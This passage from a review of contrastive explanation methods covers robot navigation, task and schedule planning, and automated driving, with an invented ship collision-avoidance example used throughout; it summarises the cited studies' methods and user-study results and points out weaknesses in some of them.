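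Rescoring the candidates works for SB-MPC because its cost function determines how a forecast affects the choice. A learned planner may not respond to a forecast in the same way. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) changed driving models' internal predictions of other vehicles to see whether the models' planned paths would change. In some cases, it raised the predicted speed of the vehicles in front, but a model trained to imitate recorded driving didn't plan to speed up. In another, correcting a wrong prediction made a model plan to go the wrong way. Citing the forecast as the reason for a learned planner's decision would be misleading without first testing whether a different forecast changes the plan as expected.

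## What have contrastive explanations shown about mobile robots' plans?

People judge a robot's route more accurately when they can compare it with good alternatives and see what each would gain and lose. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) found this in an experiment with 99 people, reported in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*. Hardly any robot studies have compared contrastive explanations with exhaustive ones, so there is much less evidence on whether contrastive explanations work better.

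### A longer route with fewer people

In *Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans*, Korpan and Epstein (2018) built Why-Plan, a method for explaining the plans of a robot that crosses an office building. The robot's planner accounts for crowding as well as distance, so the robot sometimes takes a longer route to avoid people. Someone who sees it set off in an unexpected direction may ask, "Why does your plan go this way?"

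The question doesn't state a foil, so Why-Plan makes one by guessing what the person cares about. In the running example, it assumes that the person wants the shortest path and plans a second route for that objective alone. It then scores both routes under both objectives. Let *P*<sub>R</sub> be the robot's route, *P*<sub>H</sub> the route it attributes to the person, and *R* and *H* their objectives, with lower scores better:

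$$D_H=H(P_R)-H(P_H)\ge 0,\qquad D_R=R(P_R)-R(P_H)\le 0$$

The differences have these signs because each route is best for its own objective. The program turns each difference into a phrase. In the example, *D*<sub>H</sub> is 9.6 and *D*<sub>R</sub> is −6,729, so the robot answers that there may be a "somewhat shorter" way but its own is "a lot less crowded".

This answer includes the foil's advantage, which the ship display leaves out. The phrases are rather coarse, though. "Somewhat" covers every difference in length from 1 to 10, so the person can't tell that 9.6 is nearly in the next category. The robot's objective also combines crowding with distance, so the figure of 6,729 doesn't measure crowding alone.

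A foil that is best on only one objective can be very poor on the others. In the invented ship example, keeping course and slowing down both have zero course deviation, so a planner that minimized only course deviation would rank them equally. It might return keeping course as the foil, with a total cost of 45, rather than slowing down, with a total cost of 17. The starboard turn would then look like a much clearer choice than it is.

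Korpan and Epstein ran Why-Plan in a simulated office of 60 by 90 meters, with 40 destinations. It produced an explanation in 4.9 milliseconds on average, so speed is not an obstacle. They had not yet tested it on people. The method also assumes that the person and the robot know the same facts, so an answer about crowds would not help someone who asks because they know that a door on the route is locked.

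### An alternative for every objective

Sukkerd and colleagues' method looks for a good alternative on each objective in turn, instead of guessing what the user cares about. In their example, a robot has to cross a building quickly without hitting obstacles or intruding on people. It may collide if it drives past obstacles at full speed, and it is more intrusive in private offices than in public areas.

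The planner models the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action can lead to different situations, each with a known probability. It therefore works with an expected number of collisions, such as 0.2. It multiplies each objective by a weight and picks the plan with the lowest sum.

The foils are Pareto-optimal plans, which no other plan can beat on one objective without doing worse on another. This rules out foils that nobody should want, whatever their priorities. For each objective *i*, the program finds one as follows:

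1. It takes the proposed plan's value on that objective, *D*<sub>i</sub>, such as a travel time of 5 minutes.
2. It subtracts a minimum improvement, δ<sub>i</sub>, to get a limit, θ<sub>i</sub>, such as 4 minutes.
3. It reduces the weight of that objective to a small number, *k*′<sub>i</sub>, and plans again under the limit.

For a plan π with value *Q*<sub>i</sub> and cost *C*<sub>i</sub> on each objective, the third step is

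$$\min_{\pi}\; k'_i\,C_i(\pi)+\sum_{j\ne i}k_j\,C_j(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_i(\pi)\le\theta_i$$

The limit guarantees the improvement, and the other weights keep losses on the other objectives as small as possible. The result is Pareto-optimal because every weight is still above zero. Any plan that was better on one objective and no worse on the rest would also meet the limit and have a lower weighted sum, so the planner would have found it instead.

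If no other plan improves an objective, the explanation states that the proposed plan already has the best possible value for that objective. With three objectives, the user therefore sees at most three alternatives.

If the required improvement is tiny, the alternative may be almost identical to the proposal, and the user learns little from comparing them. If it is too large, there may be no plan that meets the limit. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore allow an alternative to miss the limit at a penalty, provided it still improves on the proposal. They leave open how to set the limit and the penalty, but suggest that a user could supply the limit by asking for, say, a route under 4 minutes.

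They also exclude plans that choose between actions at random, which standard methods for this kind of problem can produce. A robot makes a particular delivery only once, and a plan that chooses at random is harder to describe.

The same procedure would work well in the invented ship example. No other maneuver beats the starboard turn on collision risk, traffic rules or speed deviation, so an alternative could improve only on the two course objectives. For both, the program would pick slowing down, which has the lowest cost on the remaining objectives. The supervisor would then see the closest alternative, with a total cost only 2 higher than the starboard turn's, rather than one of the two weaker foils.

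The method doesn't always find the closest rival, because it puts almost no weight on how much the chosen objective improves. Suppose slowing down had a risk cost of 11 instead of 9, for a total cost of 19. The program would then pick the port turn as the alternative for course deviation, because the turn's other costs come to 18, slightly less than slowing down's 19. But the turn's course deviation cost of 8 brings its total to 26.

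### What "not worth it" tells the user

The program fills in a text template for each comparison. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) gives an example in which the robot's route takes 5 minutes, has 0.2 expected collisions, and is somewhat intrusive. Another route would take 4 minutes but have 0.4 expected collisions and be very intrusive. According to the completed text, the time saved is not worth the extra collisions and intrusiveness.

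The explanation starts with what the foil does better, whereas the ship display starts with the proposal's largest saving. A user who cares mostly about time learns at once that a faster route exists and what they would give up by taking it.

The closing judgment only restates the planner's weights, but a user can infer something about those weights from the numbers. If the two routes differed only in time and collisions, the planner's weights would have to make 0.2 collisions worse than one extra minute, and so one collision worse than 5 extra minutes. A user who thinks a light bump matters less than that has reason to object. In the full example, the user can't draw this conclusion, because the planner may have rejected the faster route mainly for its intrusiveness.

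Intrusiveness also has no natural unit, so users could not interpret a total score for it. The program instead counts locations, for example five where the robot is not intrusive and two where it is somewhat intrusive. Ship developers could similarly describe the transition cost by naming the events that add to it.

### Could people tell when the robot's priorities differed from theirs?

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether people could judge if a robot's route was the best one for them. Each participant received a list of prices to treat as their own priorities, such as $1 per second of travel time. They then saw a map of the robot's proposed route, along with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. They decided whether the route was the best available at those prices and rated their confidence from 0 to 4.

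In half of the 48 questions, the robot's route was the best. In the other half, the planner had used different weights, and a better route existed. Of 106 people recruited online, 99 gave valid answers to three questions each. Of these, 49 saw only the robot's route, while 50 also saw one to three alternatives, with an explanation of why the planner had rejected them.

The odds of a correct answer were about 3.8 times higher with explanations (95 percent confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this doesn't mean people were right 3.8 times as often, although Sukkerd and colleagues describe it that way in their discussion. The coefficients of their statistical model give the following chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question.

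| | Robot's route was the best | A better route existed |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68% | 44% |
| With explanations | 89% | 75% |

Without explanations, people did slightly worse than chance when the robot's priorities differed from theirs. Garlan reports that this group tended to agree with the robot. They were also just as confident when a better route existed as when none did. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points on the scale from 0 to 4, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.74. Accuracy also improved, so the increase in confidence was justified.

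The explanations' effect on accuracy did not differ significantly between good and bad routes, so they didn't simply make people agree with the robot. In the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, by contrast, no kind of foil helped people notice wrong recommendations. The quality of the foils probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The robot's alternatives were the best the planner could find for each objective, so there was a good chance that one of them suited the participant better.

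Participants also had exact prices and could use a calculator, so if an alternative in the explanation was cheaper at those prices, they knew the robot's route wasn't the best. People without explanations had to find alternative routes on the map and estimate the values themselves. The improvement may therefore come from seeing good alternatives with their numbers, and the sentence about what was "not worth it" may have contributed nothing. A third group that saw the same alternatives without that sentence could have settled this. No group read an exhaustive account, so the experiment shows only that contrastive explanations work better than showing only the proposed route and its expected results.

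A ship's supervisor has no set values for weighing passing distance against delay, and little time to calculate. The experiment is still encouraging because it tested the judgment a supervisor has to make, which is whether a proposal that is best by the planner's weights is also best by the supervisor's own.

### Which steps of a route need explaining?

Explaining every decision in a route would be tedious. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) uses three factors to decide which steps to explain and what reasons to give. Its example is a robot on a grid of 25 squares. Each move succeeds 90 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it is.

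The first factor, selectiveness, limits the explanation to critical squares, where the choice of move makes a large difference. For each move *a* from a square *s*, the program computes the average remaining distance after the move:

$$\omega(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho(s')$$

Here *P* is the probability of ending up in square *s*′, and ρ is the expected distance from there to the destination. A square is critical if the highest and lowest values of ω differ by more than a chosen threshold. In square 10, ω is 5.667 for moving east and 9.667 for moving south. These values differ by 4, so the square is critical if the threshold is 0.

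The second factor, responsibility, is a move's value minus the lowest value of any move from the same square. It is 0 for moving east and 4 for moving south. For a robot that minimizes distance, this difference is how much shorter the route is when it moves east instead of south, which supports the explanation that moving east leads to the shortest route.

The third, constrictiveness, concerns how many choices the robot will still have later. Moving east leaves four options at critical squares farther along, and moving south leaves two. The program can therefore give "the most flexible future route" as a reason for moving east.

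This last reason is questionable because the routes that Chen and colleagues showed to participants minimized distance, and the program calculated flexibility separately. The planner would have taken a shorter route even if it was less flexible, so flexibility isn't why it chose the move, though it may be a good argument for it.

Chen and colleagues asked 100 people recruited online to rate seven versions of an explanation, including no explanation, for routes on three larger grids. Participants rated how well they understood each version and how much they trusted it to be correct. The table shows the main comparisons.

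| Comparison | Understanding | Trust | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move with "shortest route" as the reason, against the move alone | Higher | Higher | 46% against 38% |
| One move with "most flexible" as the reason, against the move alone | Higher | About the same | 48% against 32% |
| Moves at critical squares only, against every move | Lower | Lower | 26.3% against 57.7% |

People said they understood a move better when they saw a reason for it, even when the reason was flexibility. Ratings of understanding therefore can't show whether an explanation matches what the planner did. Sukkerd and colleagues avoided this problem by checking people's answers.

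Leaving out the less important moves saved time but lowered both ratings. Chen and colleagues had predicted that a version combining all three factors would improve understanding. It did not, although it took less time than the list of every move. They suspect leaving out moves was part of the reason. A complete list is easy to read on such small maps, so the result may not apply to long routes.

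The complete list in this study names each move the robot will make but gives no reasons, so it is not an exhaustive causal explanation. Winikoff's experiment came closer to the missing comparison, but his participants read short stories instead of checking routes.

Selecting the critical steps is mainly a problem for systems that explain a route before anyone asks, because a person's question usually shows which step matters. Winikoff assumes that someone who asks "why X and not F?" regards X as the first unexpected action. His program therefore leaves out the conditions that made the earlier actions possible.

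### Finding a mistake in the plan for a team of robots

A planner for a team of robots has to decide which robot does each task, when it does it and what path it takes. A user who thinks another robot should do a particular task can propose that allocation as the foil. An explanation program can check whether the robots could carry it out and, if so, compare the two solutions on measures such as time and resources. Two solutions for a whole team will differ in many ways, so the program reports only a selection of the differences.

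Such comparisons can also expose mistakes in the planner's input. Suppose someone entered too low a speed for one robot. The planner would avoid giving it distant tasks, and a user who proposed it for such a task would read that the robot would take too long. If the user knew the robot's actual speed, they could then correct the entry.

A program can also compare plans by their structure instead of their scores. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, do this with an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them. Their method uses logical rules to infer how two plans differ and an algorithm to turn the differences into a short narrative. They evaluated it against a baseline on several planning problems.

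### Letting the user object

In 2021, the group that had developed the delivery robot's explanations was working on a version that answers questions such as "Why not go that way?". As Garlan describes it, the program turns the user's suggestion into a constraint, plans again and explains what the new plan would gain and lose. The constraint can also set the order of events, for example by making the robot wait until somebody moves an obstacle. If the robot can't follow all of a suggested path, the program is meant to keep as much of it as possible.

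After each answer, the user can add another constraint or go back and try a different one. This would let them look for a better plan without knowing in advance exactly what it is. A robot that hasn't set off yet can wait for several rounds of questions more easily than a ship on a collision course.

*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of robotics research, distinguishes local questions, about a decision at a particular time, from global questions, about how the robot makes decisions in general. Global questions matter most to developers and certifiers. Garlan's talk includes work on global questions in which researchers varied the weights of travel time, safety and intrusiveness, collected the resulting plans and grouped similar ones under labels such as "the fast" and "the balanced". They also trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no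 tests, to identify the choices that separate the groups, such as whether the robot passes through a particular location. A developer could use the groups and the tree to see which weights produce which kind of behavior before looking at any single route.

### What would have changed the robot's decision?

Some newer studies answer "Why A and not B?" by stating what would have led the robot to do B. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) does this for robots controlled by a behavior tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions that determines what the robot does next. In one example, a robot runs a memory exercise in which a person has to reproduce a sequence of symbols. After a wrong answer, the robot ends the exercise, and a caregiver asks why it didn't repeat the sequence. The explanation is that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and that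 the robot would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower.

The caregiver can see from the threshold how close the decision was. A cost-based planner could provide the same information. In the invented ship example, keeping course had a risk cost of 40, and the ship would have kept course if that cost had been below 10. If the threshold were expressed as a passing distance, a supervisor could see how wrong the forecast would have to be before the proposal changed.

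Such an answer is useful only if the other situation could occur. The 2026 review stresses that in robotics, both the imagined situation and the imagined action should be physically possible. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025) tested this with real obstacles and a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot3. The robot had a learned controller and a laser sensor that measures distances. The paper's program searches for obstacle arrangements that would make the controller choose a different action, such as moving backward. The researchers then placed cardboard boxes in front of the robot to match some of these arrangements and recorded its path.

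They also searched for situations in which the robot would drive forward and possibly crash. One suggestion was to put more obstacles in front of it, which does not seem like a reason to drive forward. With a learned controller, a strange explanation can be wrong, or it can mean that the controller behaves strangely. One way to find out which is to add the obstacles and watch what the robot does. Ship developers could run the equivalent test in a simulator by moving the other vessel to where the explanation predicts a different maneuver.

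### Explanations from language models

Other recent robot studies use language models to describe what a robot is doing, without comparing its route with another. *Trust Through Transparency* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, to explain how a robot moves around people. Of 30 students and faculty members who watched the robot with and without explanations, 22 preferred the explanations and 6 were neutral. The study reports a preference score of 76.7 percent, but its formula, which counts each neutral answer as half, gives 83.3 percent. These preferences don't show whether participants could tell a good route from a bad one.

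*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) varies the information given to a language model that explains the movements of a robotic guide dog. In one condition, the model receives only obstacle information. In the other two, it also receives route information, such as upcoming turns, and one of these adds a longer history of camera frames so that the model misses fewer obstacles. The researchers expected people to find the explanations clearer and more trustworthy when the model had more information. Every participant experiences several conditions, so the study can show which information improves the explanations' ratings. Adding a condition that explains why the robot passed an obstacle on one side rather than the other would test whether a foil also improves the ratings.

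## How do contrastive explanations work for schedules and task plans?

A program usually has to construct the foil before it can explain a schedule or a task plan. It turns the user's question into an extra constraint, solves the problem again and compares the new plan with the original. SB-MPC can skip this step because it has already evaluated all 52 of its candidates, but a scheduler can't evaluate every possible schedule, since even 20 jobs can be divided among 4 machines in more than a trillion ways.

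### From a question to a new planning problem

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues work out this method in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. It has five steps:

1. The user asks why the plan does one thing rather than another.
2. The program turns the foil into a formal constraint.
3. It adds the constraint to the planning problem, so any plan for the new problem also solves the original one.
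4. The planner solves the new problem.
5. The program shows both plans and highlights the differences.

As with Garlan's delivery robot, the user can then add another constraint or go back to an earlier plan.

The main example is a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. Jerry starts at shelf 3 with pallet 1, which has to go to shelf 6. Pallet 2 is at shelf 6 and has to go to shelf 1. A robot must set up a shelf before either robot can store a pallet there, and the robots can't be at the same shelf at once. In the original plan, Tom sets up both shelves and moves out of the way, while Jerry delivers both pallets. The plan takes about 20.0 time units, which is the shortest possible.

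A user who sees Tom pass shelf 6 early on might ask why he doesn't load pallet 2 there. The program replaces the loading action with a version that records who loaded which pallet and where. It then changes the goal to also require a record of Tom loading pallet 2 at shelf 6. The planner can only meet this condition by including the action. The new plan takes about 23.5 time units.

| Event | Original plan | Plan in which Tom loads pallet 2 |
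|---|---|---|
| Jerry reaches shelf 5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Jerry leaves for shelf 6 | 8.0 | 19.0 |
| Pallet 1 is in place | 12.5 | 23.5 |
| Pallet 2 is in place | 20.0 | 20.5 |

The new plan takes longer because Jerry has to wait 11 time units at shelf 5. Tom has to set up shelf 1 before he collects pallet 2, and Jerry can't enter shelf 6 until Tom has left with it. The program highlights the actions that differ and the two total costs, but the user has to work out the reason for the delay from the lists of actions.

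The planner can also follow a suggestion without making use of it. If the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner sends him to set it up and then carries on as before. The detour makes the suggestion look pointless, even if a better plan would have used shelf 4. Krarup and colleagues describe a first step toward requiring that the added action contribute to the goal.

Krarup and colleagues chose which questions to support by asking 15 people to watch animations of three plans and write down their questions. Of the 168 questions, 151 fitted seven types, such as why an action is in the plan, why it isn't, or why it doesn't happen earlier. They conclude that most questions about plans are contrastive, but this depends partly on how they classified the questions. In 75 cases, people asked why an action was in the plan, and the foil was that the action didn't happen. People proposed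 a replacement action in only 35 questions.

### How long does the second plan take?

Krarup and colleagues measured the computing time on 12 benchmark problems about space station crews, crate depots and elevators. They generated 840 questions at random and gave the planner three minutes for each, or six for the hardest problem. They compared how long the planner took to find its first plan with and without the extra constraint. The median difference for each problem ranged from 60 seconds faster to 4 seconds slower with the constraint. In the worst case, the constraint added 117 seconds.

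The planner found no plan in time for 86 of the 840 questions, or about 10 percent. It failed most often on questions that removed an action, with 30 failures out of 120. The 86 failures have no solving time, so the median differences make the method look somewhat faster than it is.

A failure doesn't show that the user's idea is impossible, and Krarup and colleagues' program leaves the user to interpret it. The 2026 thesis *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* traces infeasible plans to conflicting conditions. It deals with systems that combine separate decisions with continuous change, such as motion, so its problems are closer to a ship's than the warehouse problem is.

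Some questions led to better plans. In one depot problem, the original plan took 256 time units, and a random question led to a plan that was 85 units shorter. The planner had run out of time before finding the best plan, and the constraint added by the question happened to steer its search toward a shorter one. The right answer to such a question is that the user's suggestion is better.

Krarup and colleagues also added up to 12 constraints, one at a time, to each of 30 problems and gave the planner five minutes to find each plan. In 20 of the problems, it still found a plan after the twelfth constraint. When it failed, the cause was usually one particularly restrictive constraint rather than the number of constraints.

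### What did users gain from the comparison?

In a second study, Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to question the warehouse plan until they were satisfied or no longer found it useful. Everyone saw the original plan next to the new one, but only half saw the differences and costs highlighted. Those with highlighting asked 5.1 questions on average and spent 24 minutes, compared with 3.7 questions and 21 minutes for the others. The median rating of the explanations was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without.

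Both groups could ask contrastive questions, so the difference shows the value of highlighting, not of contrast. The ratings measured satisfaction, not whether anyone understood the plan better. Some participants who saw the highlighting still wanted the logic behind each action, or an explanation in sentences. This fits the warehouse example, where the display doesn't explicitly show that Jerry has to wait.

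### Why is this job not on that machine?

Čyras, Letsios and colleagues (2018), in *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling (Full Paper with Proofs)*, consider how to divide jobs among identical machines to minimize the makespan, the time when the last job ends. Their program takes the schedule the user suggests and checks whether a small change would improve it, without solving the whole problem again.

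Suppose there are two machines and three jobs. Jobs 1 and 3 take one hour each, and job 2 takes two hours. A solver puts job 2 on machine 1 and jobs 1 and 3 on machine 2, for a makespan of two hours. The user asks why job 1 isn't on machine 1. Moving it there would keep machine 1 busy for three hours and machine 2 for only one.

The program applies two tests to the user's schedule. Let *C*<sub>i</sub> be the finishing time of the machine that finishes last, *C*<sub>k</sub> that of another machine, and *p*<sub>j</sub> the length of job *j* on the last machine. Moving job *j* to the other machine can't shorten the schedule if

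$$C_i-C_k\le p_j$$

Swapping it with a shorter job *l* on the other machine can't help if

$$C_i-C_k\le p_j-p_l$$

The user's schedule fails both tests. The finishing times differ by two hours and job 1 takes only one hour, so moving it to machine 2 would help. Swapping job 2 with job 3 would also help, because their lengths differ by only one hour. Either change would bring the makespan back to two hours.

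Čyras and colleagues express these tests through abstract argumentation, a formal method in which arguments can attack one another. Each possible assignment, such as "job 1 on machine 1", is an argument. Two arguments attack each other if they assign the same job to different machines. A schedule is valid if its arguments don't attack each other and together attack every argument outside the schedule.

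If moving a job would help, the program deletes an attack. Here "job 1 on machine 1" no longer attacks "job 1 on machine 2", so nothing in the user's schedule attacks that alternative. If swapping jobs would help, the program adds an attack between two arguments in the schedule, which creates a conflict. A template then turns the missing or added attack into a sentence, for example that moving job 1 to machine 2 would shorten the schedule.

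The same approach can represent a decision that someone has already made. If the machines are nurses and one is ill, every argument for assigning her a job attacks itself, so no valid schedule can include that assignment. The explanation then cites that decision instead of the makespan.

The suggested swap also shows a weakness in the other explanation. The swap puts jobs 1 and 3 on machine 1 and job 2 on machine 2, with a makespan of two hours, so the user can have job 1 on machine 1 without lengthening the schedule. Someone who read only that job 1 should move to machine 2 would wrongly conclude that it has to be there. Krarup and colleagues' method would avoid this mistake if the planner found the best schedule with job 1 on machine 1, since the two schedules compared would then have equal makespans.

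The two tests are fast. Their running time grows at most with the square of the number of jobs times the square of the number of machines, whereas finding the best schedule can become impractical for large problems. But a schedule can pass both tests without being the best. Suppose one machine has two 6-hour jobs and the other has jobs of 3, 3, 2 and 2 hours. No single move or swap shortens the 12-hour makespan, but giving each machine one job of each length would reduce it to 11 hours.

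### Changing as little as possible

A second solution can differ from the first in many ways unrelated to the user's question. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues limit these differences in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*. Their method, CMAoE, is for problems in which one system makes decisions for several people who want different things.

In their example, several people share a storage depot with limited space. Each person assigns a utility to each of their items, a number for how much they value storing it. The solver looks for the selection with the highest total utility, with a small bonus for fairness. Alice asks why her bed isn't in the depot. The program adds the constraint that it must be, and solves

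$$\max_{x'}\;\alpha f(x')-\beta\sum_{a,i}\left|x'_{a,i}-x_{a,i}\right|$$

Here *x*<sub>a,i</sub> is 1 if the original solution stores item *i* of person *a* and 0 otherwise, and *x*′ is the new solution. The function *f* is the original objective, and the sum counts the changes. In the example, Alice's bed, with a utility of 2, replaces Bob's, with a utility of 4. A short explanation gives only the loss of 2 units. With a full explanation, Alice also learns that Bob would lose his place.

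The weights α and β determine how strong the foil is. A large α gives the best solution that includes Alice's bed, even if it changes much else. A large β gives a shorter explanation, but may make her request seem to worsen the solution more than it has to. Zehtabi and colleagues compared the two settings on 100 questions for each of four kinds of problem. Both settings gave the same solution quality and number of changes in 67 of the storage questions, but in only 9 of the vehicle routing questions.

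Answering a question took less time than solving the original problem for wedding seating and vehicle routes, but more time for storage and task allocation. The two times usually differed by no more than a factor of ten. Each run was limited to 60 seconds.

Zehtabi and colleagues then showed 207 computer science students solutions that were deliberately bad for them. The students rated their satisfaction with the solution from 1 to 5 before and after reading an explanation. One group read only an apology saying that the algorithm had generated this solution. The table shows the average ratings.

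| Problem | Before | After the apology | After the loss alone | After the full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1.52 | 1.58 | 2.20 | 2.77 |
| Task allocation | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.70 | 2.59 |
| Wedding seating | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 2.54 |
| Vehicle routes | 2.14 | 2.04 | 2.63 | 2.92 |

Both contrastive explanations raised satisfaction more than the apology did and also reduced the students' desire to complain. Reducing that desire is good only if the complaints were unjustified. The study didn't include wrong solutions, so it can't show whether the explanations would also discourage justified complaints.

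A second study with 40 people compared CMAoE with explanations of what would have had to be different for the person to get what they wanted. CMAoE reduced the desire to complain significantly more than the other explanations did in the storage problem, but not in the wedding seating problem. In the seating problem, average satisfaction with the solution fell slightly, from 3.23 before the explanations to 3.09 with CMAoE and 3.00 with the other method.

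### Checking only nearby schedules

Lerouge, Gicquel and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling and generating user-centered contrastive explanations for the workforce scheduling and routing*, answer questions about employees who travel between tasks. The project came from a need at DecisionBrain, a French software company whose customers often ask why a schedule looks the way it does. One such question is "Why is Ellen not performing task 27 just after task 17?" This seems odd because Ellen passes close to task 27 on her way from task 17 to task 8.

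The program considers only schedules that differ from the original by a small change, such as inserting task 27 into Ellen's day. It first checks simple requirements. If the task demands a skill level of 2 and the employee has only level 1, that is the answer. Otherwise, the program works out the earliest time the employee could start the new task, given the tasks before it, and the latest time that still leaves room for the tasks after it. Both times also have to respect the hours when the task is available. The insertion is impossible if the earliest start is later than the latest:

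$$\text{gap}=\max(t_{\text{earliest}}-t_{\text{latest}},\,0)$$

Ellen could finish task 27 at 4:37 p.m. at the earliest, but the task is available only until 3:00 p.m. The program puts these two times into a prewritten sentence. If the question allows several insertions and none of them works, the program uses the one with the smallest gap between the two times as its example.

If an insertion is possible, the program checks whether it improves the schedule. Lerouge and colleagues rank maximizing working time above minimizing travel, so the first of these objectives on which the two schedules differ decides which schedule is better. If Ellen could do an extra task without anyone dropping another, the new schedule would be better however far she had to drive, and the program would report to the user that the suggestion improves the schedule. This can happen because the original schedules come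 from a method that doesn't guarantee the best solution.

Restricting the search makes the answers fast. Lerouge and colleagues tested 96 schedules with 17 to 80 employees and 55 to 2,014 tasks. For insertions and exchanges that left the order of the other tasks unchanged, the median answer time ranged from 0.02 to 0.12 seconds across question types. The slowest answer took 3.9 seconds.

However, the answer applies only if the rest of the schedule stays the same. If a colleague took over one of Ellen's earlier tasks, she might reach task 27 before 3:00 p.m. The program wouldn't find this solution, and the user can't tell from the sentence about 4:37 p.m. that the answer depends on Ellen's other tasks.

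### When should the washing machine run?

Liu, McAreavey and Liu (2024) tested contrastive explanations with people who had no expertise in planning. Their paper, *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning*, describes Cuttlefish, an application that schedules a home's appliances and battery for a week. Electricity prices change every hour, and the home can sell power back to the grid. Cuttlefish looks for the cheapest schedule that meets the user's requirements, such as how many washing cycles to run and when.

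A contrastive question adds a requirement, such as running one cycle on Tuesday evening. The planner then finds a new schedule, and the user sees it next to the original. In the study's price data, buying power cost between 5.88 and 35 pence per kilowatt-hour. Moving a one-kilowatt-hour cycle from the cheapest hour to the most expensive would add about 29 pence to the bill if the home bought the power from the grid both times.

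The cost of a single appliance is harder to state when several run at once. Suppose a kilowatt-hour costs 20 pence to buy and earns 10 pence when sold, and the battery supplies 2 kilowatt-hours. With no appliances running, the home earns 20 pence. One appliance that uses 1.5 kilowatt-hours reduces this to 5 pence, so it costs 15 pence. If a second, identical appliance also runs, the home has to buy 1 kilowatt-hour and pays 20 pence, so the second costs 25 pence. Comparing the bills for two complete schedules avoids having to divide the cost between the appliances.

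Liu and colleagues recruited 128 people online and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could ask contrastive questions and see explanations, while the other saw only the recommended schedule. Participants worked with two invented users who had different requirements, then rated the schedule in a questionnaire and commented in their own words. Those with explanations were more satisfied with the schedule and rated it more helpful. They also tended to show a better understanding of it.

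Only one of the two groups could ask questions, see a second schedule and compare the costs, so the benefit may have come from any of these. The experiment suggests that people find the combination useful, but it can't show that a contrastive explanation works better than another kind.

### What carries over to a ship

Solving the problem again is often too slow for collision avoidance. Cuttlefish allows its planner up to three minutes for each problem, as Krarup and colleagues did for most of theirs. In the crossing encounter, the vessels reach their closest approach after 3 minutes and 40 seconds, so a planner that used its full three minutes would leave the supervisor 40 seconds to read the answer and act. The answer would also be out of date, because both vessels would have moved 900 meters while the planner ran, whereas the pallets in a warehouse stay where they are while the user thinks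 about the next question.

Unlike SB-MPC, ship planners that search for a route would need an extra constraint to produce a foil, such as a requirement to pass behind the other vessel. Lerouge and colleagues' approach would suit these planners better than a complete new search, because the program could change one part of the route, keep the rest and check the result in much less time. It would have to show the supervisor what it had kept fixed.

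Constraints could also help answer timing questions, which the display by Jose and colleagues doesn't handle. One of Krarup and colleagues' seven question types is why an action happens at a certain time rather than earlier. For a ship, the program could require the turn to begin a minute sooner and simulate that trajectory. The supervisor could see what an earlier turn would gain and how much farther it would take the ship from its route.

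Reporting the difference in the total is less useful on a ship than in many scheduling problems, where the total is in a unit the user understands, such as hours or pence. The ship's total cost combines seven objectives and has no such unit, so the program still has to select which objectives to cite. Ranking the objectives, as Lerouge and colleagues do, would make this easy but could produce bad maneuvers. If collision risk always came first, the planner would choose a detour of any length to reduce the risk even slightly.

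A scheduling tool's user who prefers the alternative schedule can also adopt it or use it as the starting point for another question. A ship's supervisor who prefers the alternative maneuver has to take over and carry it out by hand, unless the system also offers it as an option.

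## How are contrastive explanations used in automated driving?

In research on automated driving, contrastive explanations come mostly from traffic rules, labeled recordings and simulated traffic, rather than directly from a planner's cost function. They are mostly meant for passengers, who don't have to approve a maneuver but may want to know why the car did something unexpected.

### Explaining a maneuver by the rules of the road

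*Towards Accountability* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) proposed a tree-based method for explaining an automated car's actions. Omeiza's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2022), describes how the tree combines the car's action, what its sensors detected and the road rules that applied. One path through the tree supplies the parts of a sentence saying that the car took a certain action because of a particular observation and rule.

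Different paths give different kinds of explanation. In *Explainability*, a guide for the automotive industry, Omeiza and Kunze distinguish four kinds. The examples below are for a car that stops when another vehicle pulls out of a side road.

| Question | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | Factual | "We stopped because a vehicle pulled out of the side road without giving way." |
| Why not? | Contrastive | "We can't continue because a vehicle pulled out. Vehicles on the side road must give way." |
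| What if? | Counterfactual | "If we continue, we will hit the vehicle." |
| What? | Non-causal | "We are stopping." |

*Towards Accountability*, *Why Not Explain?* (by Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues) and the thesis each report an experiment with 101 participants that compared these kinds of explanation. This is almost certainly a single study, because the thesis describes only one experiment with 101 people and lists both papers as part of the chapter that reports it. The three publications therefore don't confirm one another.

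### Did "why not" explanations help?

Omeiza recruited the participants online in the United Kingdom and assigned each to one kind of explanation. They looked at 24 driving scenarios, drawn as series of captioned still images, and imagined being passengers. The scenarios covered ordinary driving, near misses, collisions and encounters with emergency vehicles. The cars drove on the right and some road signs were new, so that British driving experience would matter less.

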